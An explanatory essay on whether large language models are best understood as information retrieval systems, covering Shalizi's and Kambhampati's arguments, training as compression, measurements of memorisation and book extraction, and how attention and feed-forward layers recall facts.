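# Are Large Language Models Information Retrieval Systems? The Claim and What It Means for Reliability

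## The claim that language models are retrieval systems

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (a *token*) that might come next. It writes an answer by drawing one token after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since about 2022, some statisticians, computer scientists and social scientists have said that these systems are best understood as a new kind of information retrieval, the family of techniques that includes library catalogues and search engines. They argue that a model compresses a vast body of human writing and outputs recombined pieces of it. Their opponents hold that training also produces representations of the world and general procedures that let a model solve problems nobody has written about.

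The dispute affects when to trust a model's answers. If a model works like a library, it should succeed mainly when its training data contains the answer or something close to it, and its errors should cluster on topics the data covers thinly. Neither pattern is guaranteed if the model can also work things out.

### How a language model produces an answer

In *pretraining*, the network learns from a collection of documents called a *corpus*. At each position in the text, it predicts the next token from the tokens before it. A program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. In *post-training*, people rate the model's answers or a program checks them, and further adjustments make the better answers more probable.

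The finished model does not contain the documents. Language models usually have between one billion and a hundred billion weights, according to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023, updated 2026). Some current models have more, but the corpus is still far too big to fit in their weights.

A user's prompt goes through the same prediction step. Software splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers also set during training. The network's layers then mix these vectors, so "court" gets a different vector in a prompt about tennis than in one about appeals. The last layer gives every token s in the vocabulary a score z(s), and the software converts the scores to probabilities by the rule P(s) ∝ exp(β·z(s)). As β increases from near zero, the choice goes from almost uniformly random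 to almost always the top-scoring token. The software draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

### How a search engine answers the same question

A search engine keeps the documents. It stores copies of pages as records and builds an index, which lists for each word the records that contain it. When a query arrives, the engine looks up the words, finds the records that match, ranks them and returns a list with a link to each. The list can be empty. (Engines that match by similarity of meaning always have some nearest record, so for them "nothing found" depends on where the designers set the cut-off.)

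Suppose a lawyer wants to know the holding (the point of law the court decided) in *Pell v. Marlow Drainage Board*. This imaginary appeal from 1931 appears in one volume of law reports, and hardly anyone has discussed it since.

| | Library catalogue | Search engine | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | An entry for each volume | Copies of documents, and an index | Weights |
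| What the lawyer gets | The shelf mark of the right volume | Pages that contain the name of the case | A sentence that states a holding |
| Source | The volume | A link with each result | None, or a citation that the model has composed like the rest of the text |
| If nothing matches | No entry | An empty list, or pages plainly about something else | Often a holding all the same |

A model can also reply that it does not know the case, and post-training can make such replies more common. But the model generates that reply too as a probable continuation of the prompt, without looking anything up. Many products now let a model call a search engine. The combined system has different properties, and the argument below concerns only the model by itself.

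### Shalizi's argument

Shalizi's essay *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) gives the fullest statement of the retrieval claim. He writes that models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". His argument combines mathematical steps with interpretive ones, and the difference affects what one can infer about errors.

He begins with pretraining, which fits a model by maximum likelihood. The program adjusts the weights θ to make the training text as probable as possible, which means maximising the sum of log P_θ(next token | earlier tokens) over the corpus. The logarithm is a *proper scoring function*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true frequencies. If "dismissed" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and "allowed" 30%, no forecast scores better on average than 70% and 30%. Pretraining therefore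 pushes a model towards the distribution of text in its corpus. This is a mathematical result, but it assumes that the network is flexible enough, and the text plentiful enough, for the fit to come close.

Shalizi treats prompting as conditioning. A probability model of whole texts implies a probability for each way of continuing a given beginning, and an answer is a sample from those continuations. This is true by definition for a model that has only been pretrained. In the lawyer's case, the output is whatever tends to follow such a question in legal writing, usually a confident statement of a holding.

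Most prompts, though, occur nowhere in the corpus, and a plain record of what followed them would be blank. Here Shalizi appeals to smoothing. The model treats different-looking contexts as similar and pools what came after them, which is why it gives sensible-looking output "rather than NA", the statistician's code for a missing value. Behind this stands a formal identity. *Attention*, the operation by which a network's layers mix token vectors, is a case of kernel smoothing, a method that E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson published independently in 1964. To estimate a value at a new point x₀, one averages the known values yᵢ at other points xᵢ, giving more weight to points that resemble x₀:

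estimate(x₀) = Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x₀) / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x₀)

With the similarity function K(u, v) = exp(u · Wv), where W is a matrix that training sets, this is attention.

The identity is exact, but it is too narrow to support the whole argument. Attention averages over tokens in the current text. To be a kind of retrieval system, a model would have to pool across training contexts, which are no longer available to average over. Whatever does this pooling is spread through the weights, and Shalizi's notebook describes it as "some sort of complicated implicit smoothing". That is a reasonable description of the whole network, but not a theorem about it.

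Shalizi then concludes that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, that they lack even the kind of goal a thermostat has, and that they are not reasoning or planning systems. He says that telling a model to be an agent only conditions it to produce the sort of text that follows a description of an agent. These conclusions are interpretations that do not follow from the mathematics. The training objective depends on the model's output, not on how the network computes it. For example, given the prompt "3,418 × 297 =", a model that fits correct arithmetic well will put most of its probability on 1,015,146, and its likelihood score is the same whether the weights produce that answer by pooling similar sums or by carrying out a multiplication. Shalizi is more cautious about this in his notebook than in his essay. In the notebook, he writes that a minimal predictor that gets the next symbol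 right reveals a lot about the process behind the symbols, and he calls it "a fascinating and important question" whether anything like that happens in language models.

Shalizi can prove one limit. A model with a fixed maximum context is a finite-order Markov chain, so anything further back than the window has no effect on its output. Suppose a source produces 0s and 1s, and the 1s come only in runs of even length. Predicting it takes one bit of memory, to record whether the current run is odd or even so far. A model with a window of a thousand symbols has no such bit, and once a run is longer than the window, the window's contents don't show whether the run is odd or even. Shalizi says he has no idea what this implies in practice. It seems to imply very little for the lawyer's question, which fits easily inside any window.

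Post-training matters more to the argument. Shalizi allows in a footnote that a model can be trained towards a distribution other than that of its corpus, and that learning from human ratings does this to some extent. The point is more important for the reasoning models that have appeared since 2024, which write long intermediate text before they answer. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model R1: the model generated several attempts at each question, a program checked the final answers, and training raised the probability of the attempts that ended correctly. Such a model produces text that resembles the attempts that passed the check, which can be very different from text that people wrote. Quanta Magazine's essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a reasoning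 model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026, though it also describes the science of AI reasoning as "far from settled". After that result, a flat statement that models do not reason is much harder to defend than it was in April 2025.

In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a March 2026 talk, Shalizi widens his earlier formula and calls generative AI "information retrieval and synthesis". In the slides, which the economist Brad DeLong reposted under the same title, Shalizi says that models do not just repeat their corpus and that they produce things they could never have memorised. On his account, they have learned formulas, such as templates, genres, stereotypes and the standard layout of a scientific paper. Human culture also relies largely on formulas, which he regards as traditions, so he sees a model as tradition in mechanical form. He borrows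 the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living person, and intellect, the common stock of stored habits and signs, such as the alphabet. Models supply intellect. The computer scientist Ben Recht, in *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), remarks that nobody disputes the combination of retrieval and synthesis. He is probably right, but this claim is weaker, since nearly everything in dispute is now about what "synthesis" covers.

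### Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval"

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, takes a similar view. His paper *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) describes language models as "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the nth word from the n−1 words before it, and the simplest way to build one is to keep a table of which words followed which sequences. His tutorial slides, *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning* (2024), calculate the size of this table for the original ChatGPT, with a context of 3,000 words and a vocabulary of about 50,000. It would need 50,000³⁰⁰⁰ rows, a number with more than 14,000 digits, and almost every entry would be zero. The network replaces the table with a function of about 175 billion weights, which is far smaller than the table and has fewer zero entries.

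A row of zeros in the table means that nothing like the prompt has come up before, much like an empty list of results from a search engine. The compression that lets a model respond to a new prompt also removes the zeros that would signal this.

Kambhampati distinguishes language models from databases and search engines. A database returns the records that exactly match a query, and a search engine returns similar records unaltered. A model returns a likely completion, which need not be any stored record, so, he writes, it is not even guaranteed to have memorised a complete answer. He states in his slides that models "do not index and retrieve". Without records or an index, the retrieval claim amounts to a prediction that a model will do well where the corpus holds many similar problems with their solutions, and badly where someone has disguised the similarity. His group tried such a disguise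 by altering the names in planning problems.

He also distinguishes style, which is a property of a whole distribution of texts, from correctness, which is a property of a single statement. A model can learn how a holding sounds from thousands of other judgments, but it cannot learn from them what the court decided in *Pell*.

His position on reasoning models is less settled. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that post-training against a checker amounts to "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". The checker does the reasoning, and training stores the benefit in the weights. This works only if the model already gets at least one of several guesses right, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. They write that "the jury is still out" on whether such models have moved beyond approximate retrieval. The phrase about compiling is apt, but it stretches the concept of retrieval.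 If training can compile a procedure that works on new problems, calling the result retrieval no longer gives any reason to expect the model to fail on them.

### Farrell and Gopnik on models as cultural technology

Shalizi develops an idea from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who compares language models to libraries, print and writing. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025), published in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell traces her reasoning to research on children. Children experiment and discover causal relations that nobody has told them about. A language model has only the text that earlier experimenters left behind, so Gopnik and her co-authors treat it as a means of passing on knowledge and doubt that it can discover much that is new.

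*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), a *Science* article by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans, extends the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses a great deal of detail about production into one usable number, and most of the detail is lost. A model does something similar to text. They argue that a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. They do not think that a model is just a catalogue, because it can also reorganise what it summarises, turning ornate prose into plain language or an argument into metaphor.

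Much of this argument concerns what models are for, and would hold whatever the weights compute. But the article also makes claims about reliability. Because training aims at good average performance, the authors expect models to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones. Farrell and Shalizi, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), add that a model may give no sign that it is in a rare or new situation. This follows from the statistics of fitting, and it places *Pell* among the situations where errors are most likely. The article also states that false answers are endemic because models "have no conception of truth and falsity." That is a claim about what happens inside models, and the comparison with markets and libraries does not establish it.

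### Three versions of the claim

These authors do not all mean the same thing by retrieval, and an observation that sinks one version can leave another untouched.

On the *copying version*, the weights store passages of training text, and an answer is one of those passages or several spliced together. None of the writers cited above believes this. The closest to it, as the literary scholar Ted Underwood describes them, are the researchers who dismissed models as "parrots" with a huge repertoire of templates. Shalizi, in his notebook, likens prompting to searching a library for passages close to the prompt, but he adds that the model generates new text. A correct and specific answer is evidence against the copying version if no long stretch of it appears in the training text. Short matches don't count, since any English sentence can be spliced together from single words. The copying version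 fails as a general account because the weights don't have room for all the training text, although it may still be true of particular passages.

Shalizi and Kambhampati hold the *smoothing version*, in which an answer is a draw from a distribution that training has estimated from the corpus by pooling similar contexts. The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds a closely related view, that predicting text does not by itself give a system a model of the world. Reliable success on problems whose nearest neighbours in the corpus suggest a wrong answer would count against the smoothing version, as would finding a mechanism inside a network that computes the answer. The claim is testable only if somebody fixes a measure of similarity in advance. Otherwise, two multiplication problems could count as similar whenever the same procedure solves both, in which case carrying out the procedure would also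 be smoothing and no result could refute the claim.

The *access version* is the weakest. It holds that, whatever happens inside a model, its use is to give people access to what others have written. Farrell, Gopnik, Evans and Shalizi defend it together in *Science*. A model can produce new text without contradicting this view. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a simple program that swaps the names in a sentence and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence is new, false and meaningful, and all its meaning comes from text that people wrote. They argue that a model that coins a new name for a new thing does pose a problem for the library view, since no earlier document used the name for that thing. They think that beliefs and intentions in the model would explain such cases more simply. Their argument persuades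 only readers with some sympathy for interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has beliefs exactly when attributing beliefs explains its behaviour well.

A less philosophical test is whether models produce valuable results that depend little on any document, such as skills they learned by trial against a checker. Even if the access version passes that test, we can infer little from it about errors. A model that gives access to other people's writing may still garble it, and the lawyer needs to know whether it does.

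## Training as compression, and how much text survives word for word

People who hold the retrieval claim often describe training as compression. They are right in one sense, because predicting a text and compressing it are the same problem in information theory. But that doesn't mean the weights are a compressed copy of the corpus. How much of the corpus they contain has to be measured, and it varies enormously from one text to another.

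### Why predicting text and compressing it are the same task

A lossless compressor turns a file into a shorter string of bits, from which a program can rebuild the file exactly. It saves space by giving short codes to likely content and long codes to unlikely content, so it needs an estimate of what is likely. A language model provides one for every token. With those estimates, the ideal code for a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ has a length of

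L = Σᵢ −log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) bits.

Encoding a token takes one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, ten bits if the probability was 1/1,024, and no bits if it was 1.

*Arithmetic coding*, a method from the 1970s, gets very close to this length. Suppose the message is "The appeal failed", which has three tokens. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the actual token's slice, divides that slice in the same way among the possible second tokens, and repeats the process for the third.

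| Token | Probability the model gave it | Interval that remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/2 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 bit |
| appeal | 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 2 bits |
| failed | 1/2 | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 1 bit |

The last interval is 1/16 wide. Every binary fraction that begins 0.0100 lies inside it, so the coder sends the four bits 0100. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and recovers the tokens whose slices contain that number. Both sides also need some way to mark the end of the message. If the model had given each token a probability of 1/8, the message would have taken nine bits. Rounding adds less than two bits in total, however long the text is.

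Pretraining maximises the sum of the log probabilities of the corpus, which is −L. Improving the model's predictions of the corpus therefore also shortens the file that an arithmetic coder would produce from it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) treats compression performance as depending almost entirely on how well the model predicts.

The equivalence also means that a compressor can act as a generator. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) generated data with the ordinary compression program gzip. They gave each possible next byte b the probability 2^(ℓ(x) − ℓ(xb)), where ℓ(x) and ℓ(xb) are the lengths of the compressed file before and after adding b. The method works, though when they used it to complete half-finished pictures, the results were much noisier than a language model's.

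Their main experiment used language models as compressors. The largest was Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, trained mainly on text. They tested it on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, photographs and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, not counting the weights.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
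| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, made for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, made for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla on photographs and speech, 43.4% and 16.4%. Either way it beat the specialised formats.)

Recall may explain part of the Wikipedia result, since Wikipedia was in Chinchilla's training corpus, but the photographs and recordings almost certainly were not. Chinchilla compressed them by picking up regularities within each 2,048-byte chunk as it processed the chunk. So a model can compress a file very well even when its weights contain nothing of that file.

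The compressed size should also include the model's weights. Delétang and colleagues store each weight in two bytes, which makes Chinchilla 140 gigabytes. With the weights included, the compressed version of a gigabyte of Wikipedia is about 14,000% of the original size. A compressed archive consists of the model and a string of code bits, and both are needed to rebuild the text. Nobody keeps such a string for a language model's corpus. If the decoder is given random bits instead, it produces a random sample from the model's distribution, and a chatbot's answer is a sample of the same kind. Researchers have separately studied what the weights preserve on their own by filling networks with data until they can store no more.

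### How much the weights can hold

Memorization is easiest to measure on text with no patterns. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small networks on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no string helps to predict another. After training, they computed the code length L of every string under the network. If L fell from 704 bits to 100 for a string, the network holds 604 bits of information about it. They added up these savings over the whole training set.

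When trained on only a few strings, the networks stored all of them. As the sets grew, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (another word for a weight). This held for networks from 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision is not used for storage. The figure is a lower bound, because a better training method might store more.

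Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge language models store. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and described each person in varied English sentences. Each person's details, excluding the name, amount to about 47.6 bits. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the networks stored about 2 bits of this knowledge per parameter, largely regardless of their depth and width. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

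These two figures are compatible because they count different things. Morris and colleagues count every token, and a model has to store every token of a random string. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, so their total leaves out any capacity used to store the wording of the sentences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also uses random data, but has the network memorise random labels and finds only about 0.8 bits. There is probably no single constant. For rough estimates, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits.

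Real training is also less efficient than these experiments. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of worthless text with each token of biography and showed the networks each fact 100 times, the networks' capacity for the biographies fell to a twentieth. When they put a special token at the start of each useful passage, capacity fell only by half. They compare this to putting the site's domain name in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. The result suggests that a network can learn which sources to devote its capacity to, if something in the text identifies them.

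One of Meta's Llama 3 models has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits each, the parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. At four bytes per token, a common rule of thumb for English, the corpus is about 60 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times as much.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because capacity is a count of information and plain text is a wasteful way to store information. But suppose the corpus shrank to 8.3% of its size, as Wikipedia did with Chinchilla. It would still fill 5 terabytes, about 1,400 times the model's capacity. (Morris and colleagues put the same corpus at about 7 terabytes on disk. That is less than four bits per token, so it can only refer to compressed text.)

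The weights therefore can't contain most of the training text in any encoding, but they have plenty of room for copies of particular works. At the same compression rate, *The Great Gatsby* takes up about 22 kilobytes, so 3.6 gigabytes would hold about 160,000 books of that length. The real limit is lower because the weights must also hold whatever makes such strong compression possible, but a model could still contain a large number of books if training used the capacity that way.

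Experiments partly show what happens when a model is trained on more text than it can store. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on web pages after carefully removing duplicates. They had to separate information about a particular passage from general skill, since a model might answer "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with the right 31 digits because it has stored them or because it can multiply. They therefore counted a passage as memorised only to the extent that the model predicted it better than a reference model trained on far more text. With small training sets, their models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. Once the text exceeded the model's capacity, memorisation of individual passages declined and predictions of unseen text began to improve. With the largest sets, the models completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had not been trained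 on. One explanation they offer is that a model that cannot store each passage separately has to share information between passages.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) describes a similar transition in diffusion models, which people use mostly for images. With little training data, the models reproduced training examples, and with much more, they produced new ones. Near the boundary, a small share of outputs were neither, because they matched nothing in the training set but the model produced them repeatedly. In older kinds of memory network, such false memories can be blends of stored patterns. These outputs may be the closest match in this literature to the splicing that the copying version describes, and they become rarer as the training set grows. Ordinary language models may behave differently.

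### Deciding whether a model has memorised a passage

Real corpora are full of duplicates, which complicates the earlier result about them. To find out what text large models have kept, researchers need a test they can apply to a single passage, and they have used several definitions of "kept."

The simplest test is for *verbatim memorisation*. The tester gives the model the beginning of a passage from the corpus, often 50 tokens, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. A more informative variant skips the sampling and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each of those next 50 tokens in turn. The product is usually tiny, so a high value over a long passage is striking. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, the product would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

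A short word-for-word match with the training text may mean very little. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model might well complete with "John Doe". The sentence may be in the corpus, but "John Doe" is such a common placeholder that the model would probably produce it even if the sentence weren't there.

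*Counterfactual memorisation* deals with this directly. It is the difference between how well models predict a passage when their training text included it and how well they predict it when their training text left it out:

mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

This definition best fits the ordinary meaning of the word, but it requires a new training run for each passage. Tiwari and colleagues did this for 50 passages with a 124-million-parameter network. Nobody could do it for thousands of passages and a large commercial model.

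They propose a substitute that needs less computation, *prior-aware memorisation*. For a beginning p and a continuation s, it requires both P(s | p) and the ratio P(s | p) / P(s) to be high, where P(s) is the average probability of s after thousands of unrelated beginnings. A passage that ended with the name of the Watergate prosecutor Leon Jaworski scored only 3.0 on this ratio, while one that ended with the obscure "Autonomie Club" scored 3,358. On the largest LLaMA and OPT models, from 2022 and 2023, between 55% and 90% of the passages that had passed the verbatim test failed this one. Short names of people, places and organisations failed most often. On their 50 test passages, the ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation, so it ranks passages fairly well but gives only a rough count of how many are memorised.

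Morris and colleagues go further and argue that generating a passage never proves memorisation by itself, since people can coax a model into producing almost any string. One well-known test searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if it finds one. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used this test to get Llama 2 13B to produce a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended.

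Their remedy is to compare training passages with matched text that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training. A passage counts as memorised only if its probability exceeds a threshold that unseen passages almost never reach. In a test on OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose corpus is public, the model correctly continued 7.5% of training passages for ten tokens, compared with about 1.8% of unseen ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary predictability. This seems the right standard, and it puts many earlier figures for short passages in doubt. However, it depends on finding comparable unseen text, and a passage that fails the test may still be in the weights in a form the prompt did not bring out.

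### Size, repetition and whole books

Early work on large models found that memorisation depended mainly on model size and repeated text. According to a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), *Beyond the Black Box*, Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that memorisation was more widespread than people had believed and would probably get worse as models grew. In the same year, Kandpal and colleagues identified repeated text as the main reason attackers could recover training data. When they retrained models on a corpus without the repeats, the risk dropped considerably. Later work showed that near-duplicates also contribute. A model can piece together a passage from many partly overlapping versions, an effect called mosaic memory.

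Tiwari and colleagues also found that bigger models reproduce more training text, but the share of that text that passes their prior-aware test generally falls. Part of the increase in verbatim output therefore seems to come from better prediction rather than more storage.

Models of similar size can differ greatly in how much they seem to memorize. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the inputs of eight code-writing models and recorded how sharply the output got worse. StarCoder, whose training data included the APPS set of programming problems, had sensitivity scores of up to 0.8 on that set. QwenCoder mostly stayed below 0.4 across the sets tested. High sensitivity is only indirect evidence of memorization, since the output may also get worse because the model never learned the subject well.

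*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of particular works. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, so the researchers could calculate probabilities exactly. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Moving through each book ten characters at a time, they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a continuation as memorised if its probability was above 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A book's *coverage* is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one memorised continuation.

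Averages hide large differences between books. For Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 passed. Coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, but about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and almost all of George Orwell's *1984* was in the weights. *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel whose author had sued Meta, stayed below 0.4% on every model. The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and it produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They stress that this was an extreme case.

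As a control, they ran the same procedure on books published in 2025, after the model was trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came near the threshold. Models can memorise popular quotations without memorising much else of a book. Models that otherwise showed little trace of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* had memorised the same two passages from it, both of which appear all over the internet.

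A book's popularity does not fully explain how much of it a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B had 49% coverage of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Meta's earlier Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B but had memorised far less of *Harry Potter*. At a higher threshold of 1%, coverage was 25% for the older model and 91% for the newer one. These differences must come from how the developers prepared the data or ran the training, but they have not published enough to identify the cause.

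Low coverage in this test doesn't guarantee that a book is absent. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* was about 12.5% when the model was given 50 tokens, but nearly 80% when it was given 800. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that allowing a few tokens to differ from the original raised the share of Wikipedia passages recoverable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages had an over 85% chance of being copied nearly exactly, even though the chance of an exact copy was zero.

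The matched comparison of July 2026 raises the estimates for long passages further. For 50-token continuations from books, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gives unseen text such low probabilities that anything above 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, indicates memorisation. The older threshold of 0.1% therefore missed a great deal of memorised text. But a continuation with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would never appear in practice, so Cooper and colleagues propose calling a passage extractable only if it passes the matched test and is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

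All of these figures come from open-weight models, because the tests need the probability of every token and the developers of closed models seldom release it. If closed models are similar, a lawyer who asks one for a famous passage from a landmark judgment has a good chance of getting it word for word. *Pell v. Marlow Drainage Board* appears in one volume, so training on it may have shifted some probabilities without making the model able to reproduce the text. The model can produce a fluent quotation in both cases, and the lawyer can't tell from the wording whether it was memorized or made up.

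Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies in the legal sense. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court held in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of the lyrics of nine German songs, because simple prompts made the models output them. The court held this even though the lyrics existed in the models only as numerical values. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had found that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because they neither stored nor reproduced them. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and the London judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. In the United States, according to Cooper and colleagues, courts have so far been unreceptive to the argument that a model is a derivative work of the books in its corpus. Cooper and colleagues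 think the answer should depend on the particular model and book, which also makes it hard for authors to sue as a group. Given the measurements above, the Munich and London courts could both have been right about the works before them, though they were also applying different laws.

### From "it compresses" to "it only stores"

Even if training is compression, a trained model may be more than a store of compressed text, because the best way to compress something is often to replace it with a rule.

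A table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers below 100,000 has 10 billion entries and, at up to ten digits each, would take about 100 gigabytes to write out. Storing each pair only once in an efficient binary code would still take about 20 gigabytes, several times what an 8-billion-parameter model can hold. A program that multiplies takes a few lines. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is called the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*. No procedure can compute this length for every string, but for the table it is clearly tiny. The short program can also multiply numbers above 100,000, which the table doesn't cover. Here the ideal compressor would be a calculator, and it would be misleading to describe its answers as retrieved.

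Random strings, the opposite case, have no shorter description, so a network can only store them or fail to reproduce them, which is why Morris and colleagues chose them. Human writing lies between the two. Spelling, grammar and arithmetic have rules that cover many cases, but a stranger's date of birth has to be stored. The holding in *Pell* mostly has to be stored too. The same model can therefore store some things and work out others, and "compression" covers both.

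Even if a rule would compress the data best, training may not have found it. Pretraining reduces L, the length of the code, but takes no account of the size of the weights, which the developers fix in advance. Delétang and colleagues counted both for small networks and found that each amount of data had a best model size, beyond which extra parameters added more to the total length than they saved. Pretraining has no such penalty, so a network with spare capacity can score perfectly on a multiplication table by memorising it. A network is pushed towards learning a rule when it lacks the capacity to memorise every case or when new cases keep appearing in the training text. Some small networks trained on arithmetic first memorise the table and later learn the rule, a change that researchers call *grokking*.

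Even under that pressure, training may not produce the shortest program, because it adjusts the weights in small steps. It could produce a patchwork of partial rules and memorized cases that predicts common sums well but gets unusual ones wrong. Ordinary text contains few unusual sums, so the patchwork might compress it almost as well as the true rule would. Telling the two apart requires testing the model on unfamiliar problems or examining what the network does with familiar ones.

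## How a trained network recalls a fact

Researchers have looked most closely at how networks recall simple facts. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", even a fairly small language model continues with "Seattle". It has no document to consult, so the link between the tower and the city must be somewhere in its weights. By interfering with the network partway through its calculation, researchers have worked out roughly how the link reaches the output.

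Each layer has two parts. The *attention* part moves information between tokens, and the *feed-forward* part works on each token's vector separately. Both add their results to each token's vector, which then goes to the next layer. After the last layer, the vector at the final token, "of", determines the probabilities for the next token.

### Attention as weighted matching

The attention part consists of several *heads* that run side by side. A head multiplies every token's vector by three matrices that training has set, which gives each token a query q, a key k and a value v. The head then compares the query at token i with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights:

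aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector. The head's output at token i is the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, which a fourth matrix converts into an update to the token's vector. This averaging is the kernel smoothing in Shalizi's argument, with the match between query and key as the measure of similarity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query at "of" scores 4 against "Needle", 2 against "city" and 0 against each of the other six words. The weights are then about 80% for "Needle", 11% for "city" and 1.5% for each of the others, so most of the head's output at "of" comes from "Needle". If every score were 0, each word would get a weight of 1/8 and the head would still output an average over all eight words.

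### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The feed-forward part also matches by similarity, but it compares the vector with patterns in the weights instead of with other words in the prompt. Leaving out small constants, its output for a vector x is

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where f, in its simplest form, replaces negative numbers with zero. The keys kᵢ and values vᵢ are rows of two weight matrices, so they stay the same whatever the prompt. The more closely x matches a key, the more of that key's value goes into the output.

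Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) called these pairs memories in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* and examined what activates them. They used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 memories in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they found the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, the passages mostly shared wording, such as ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

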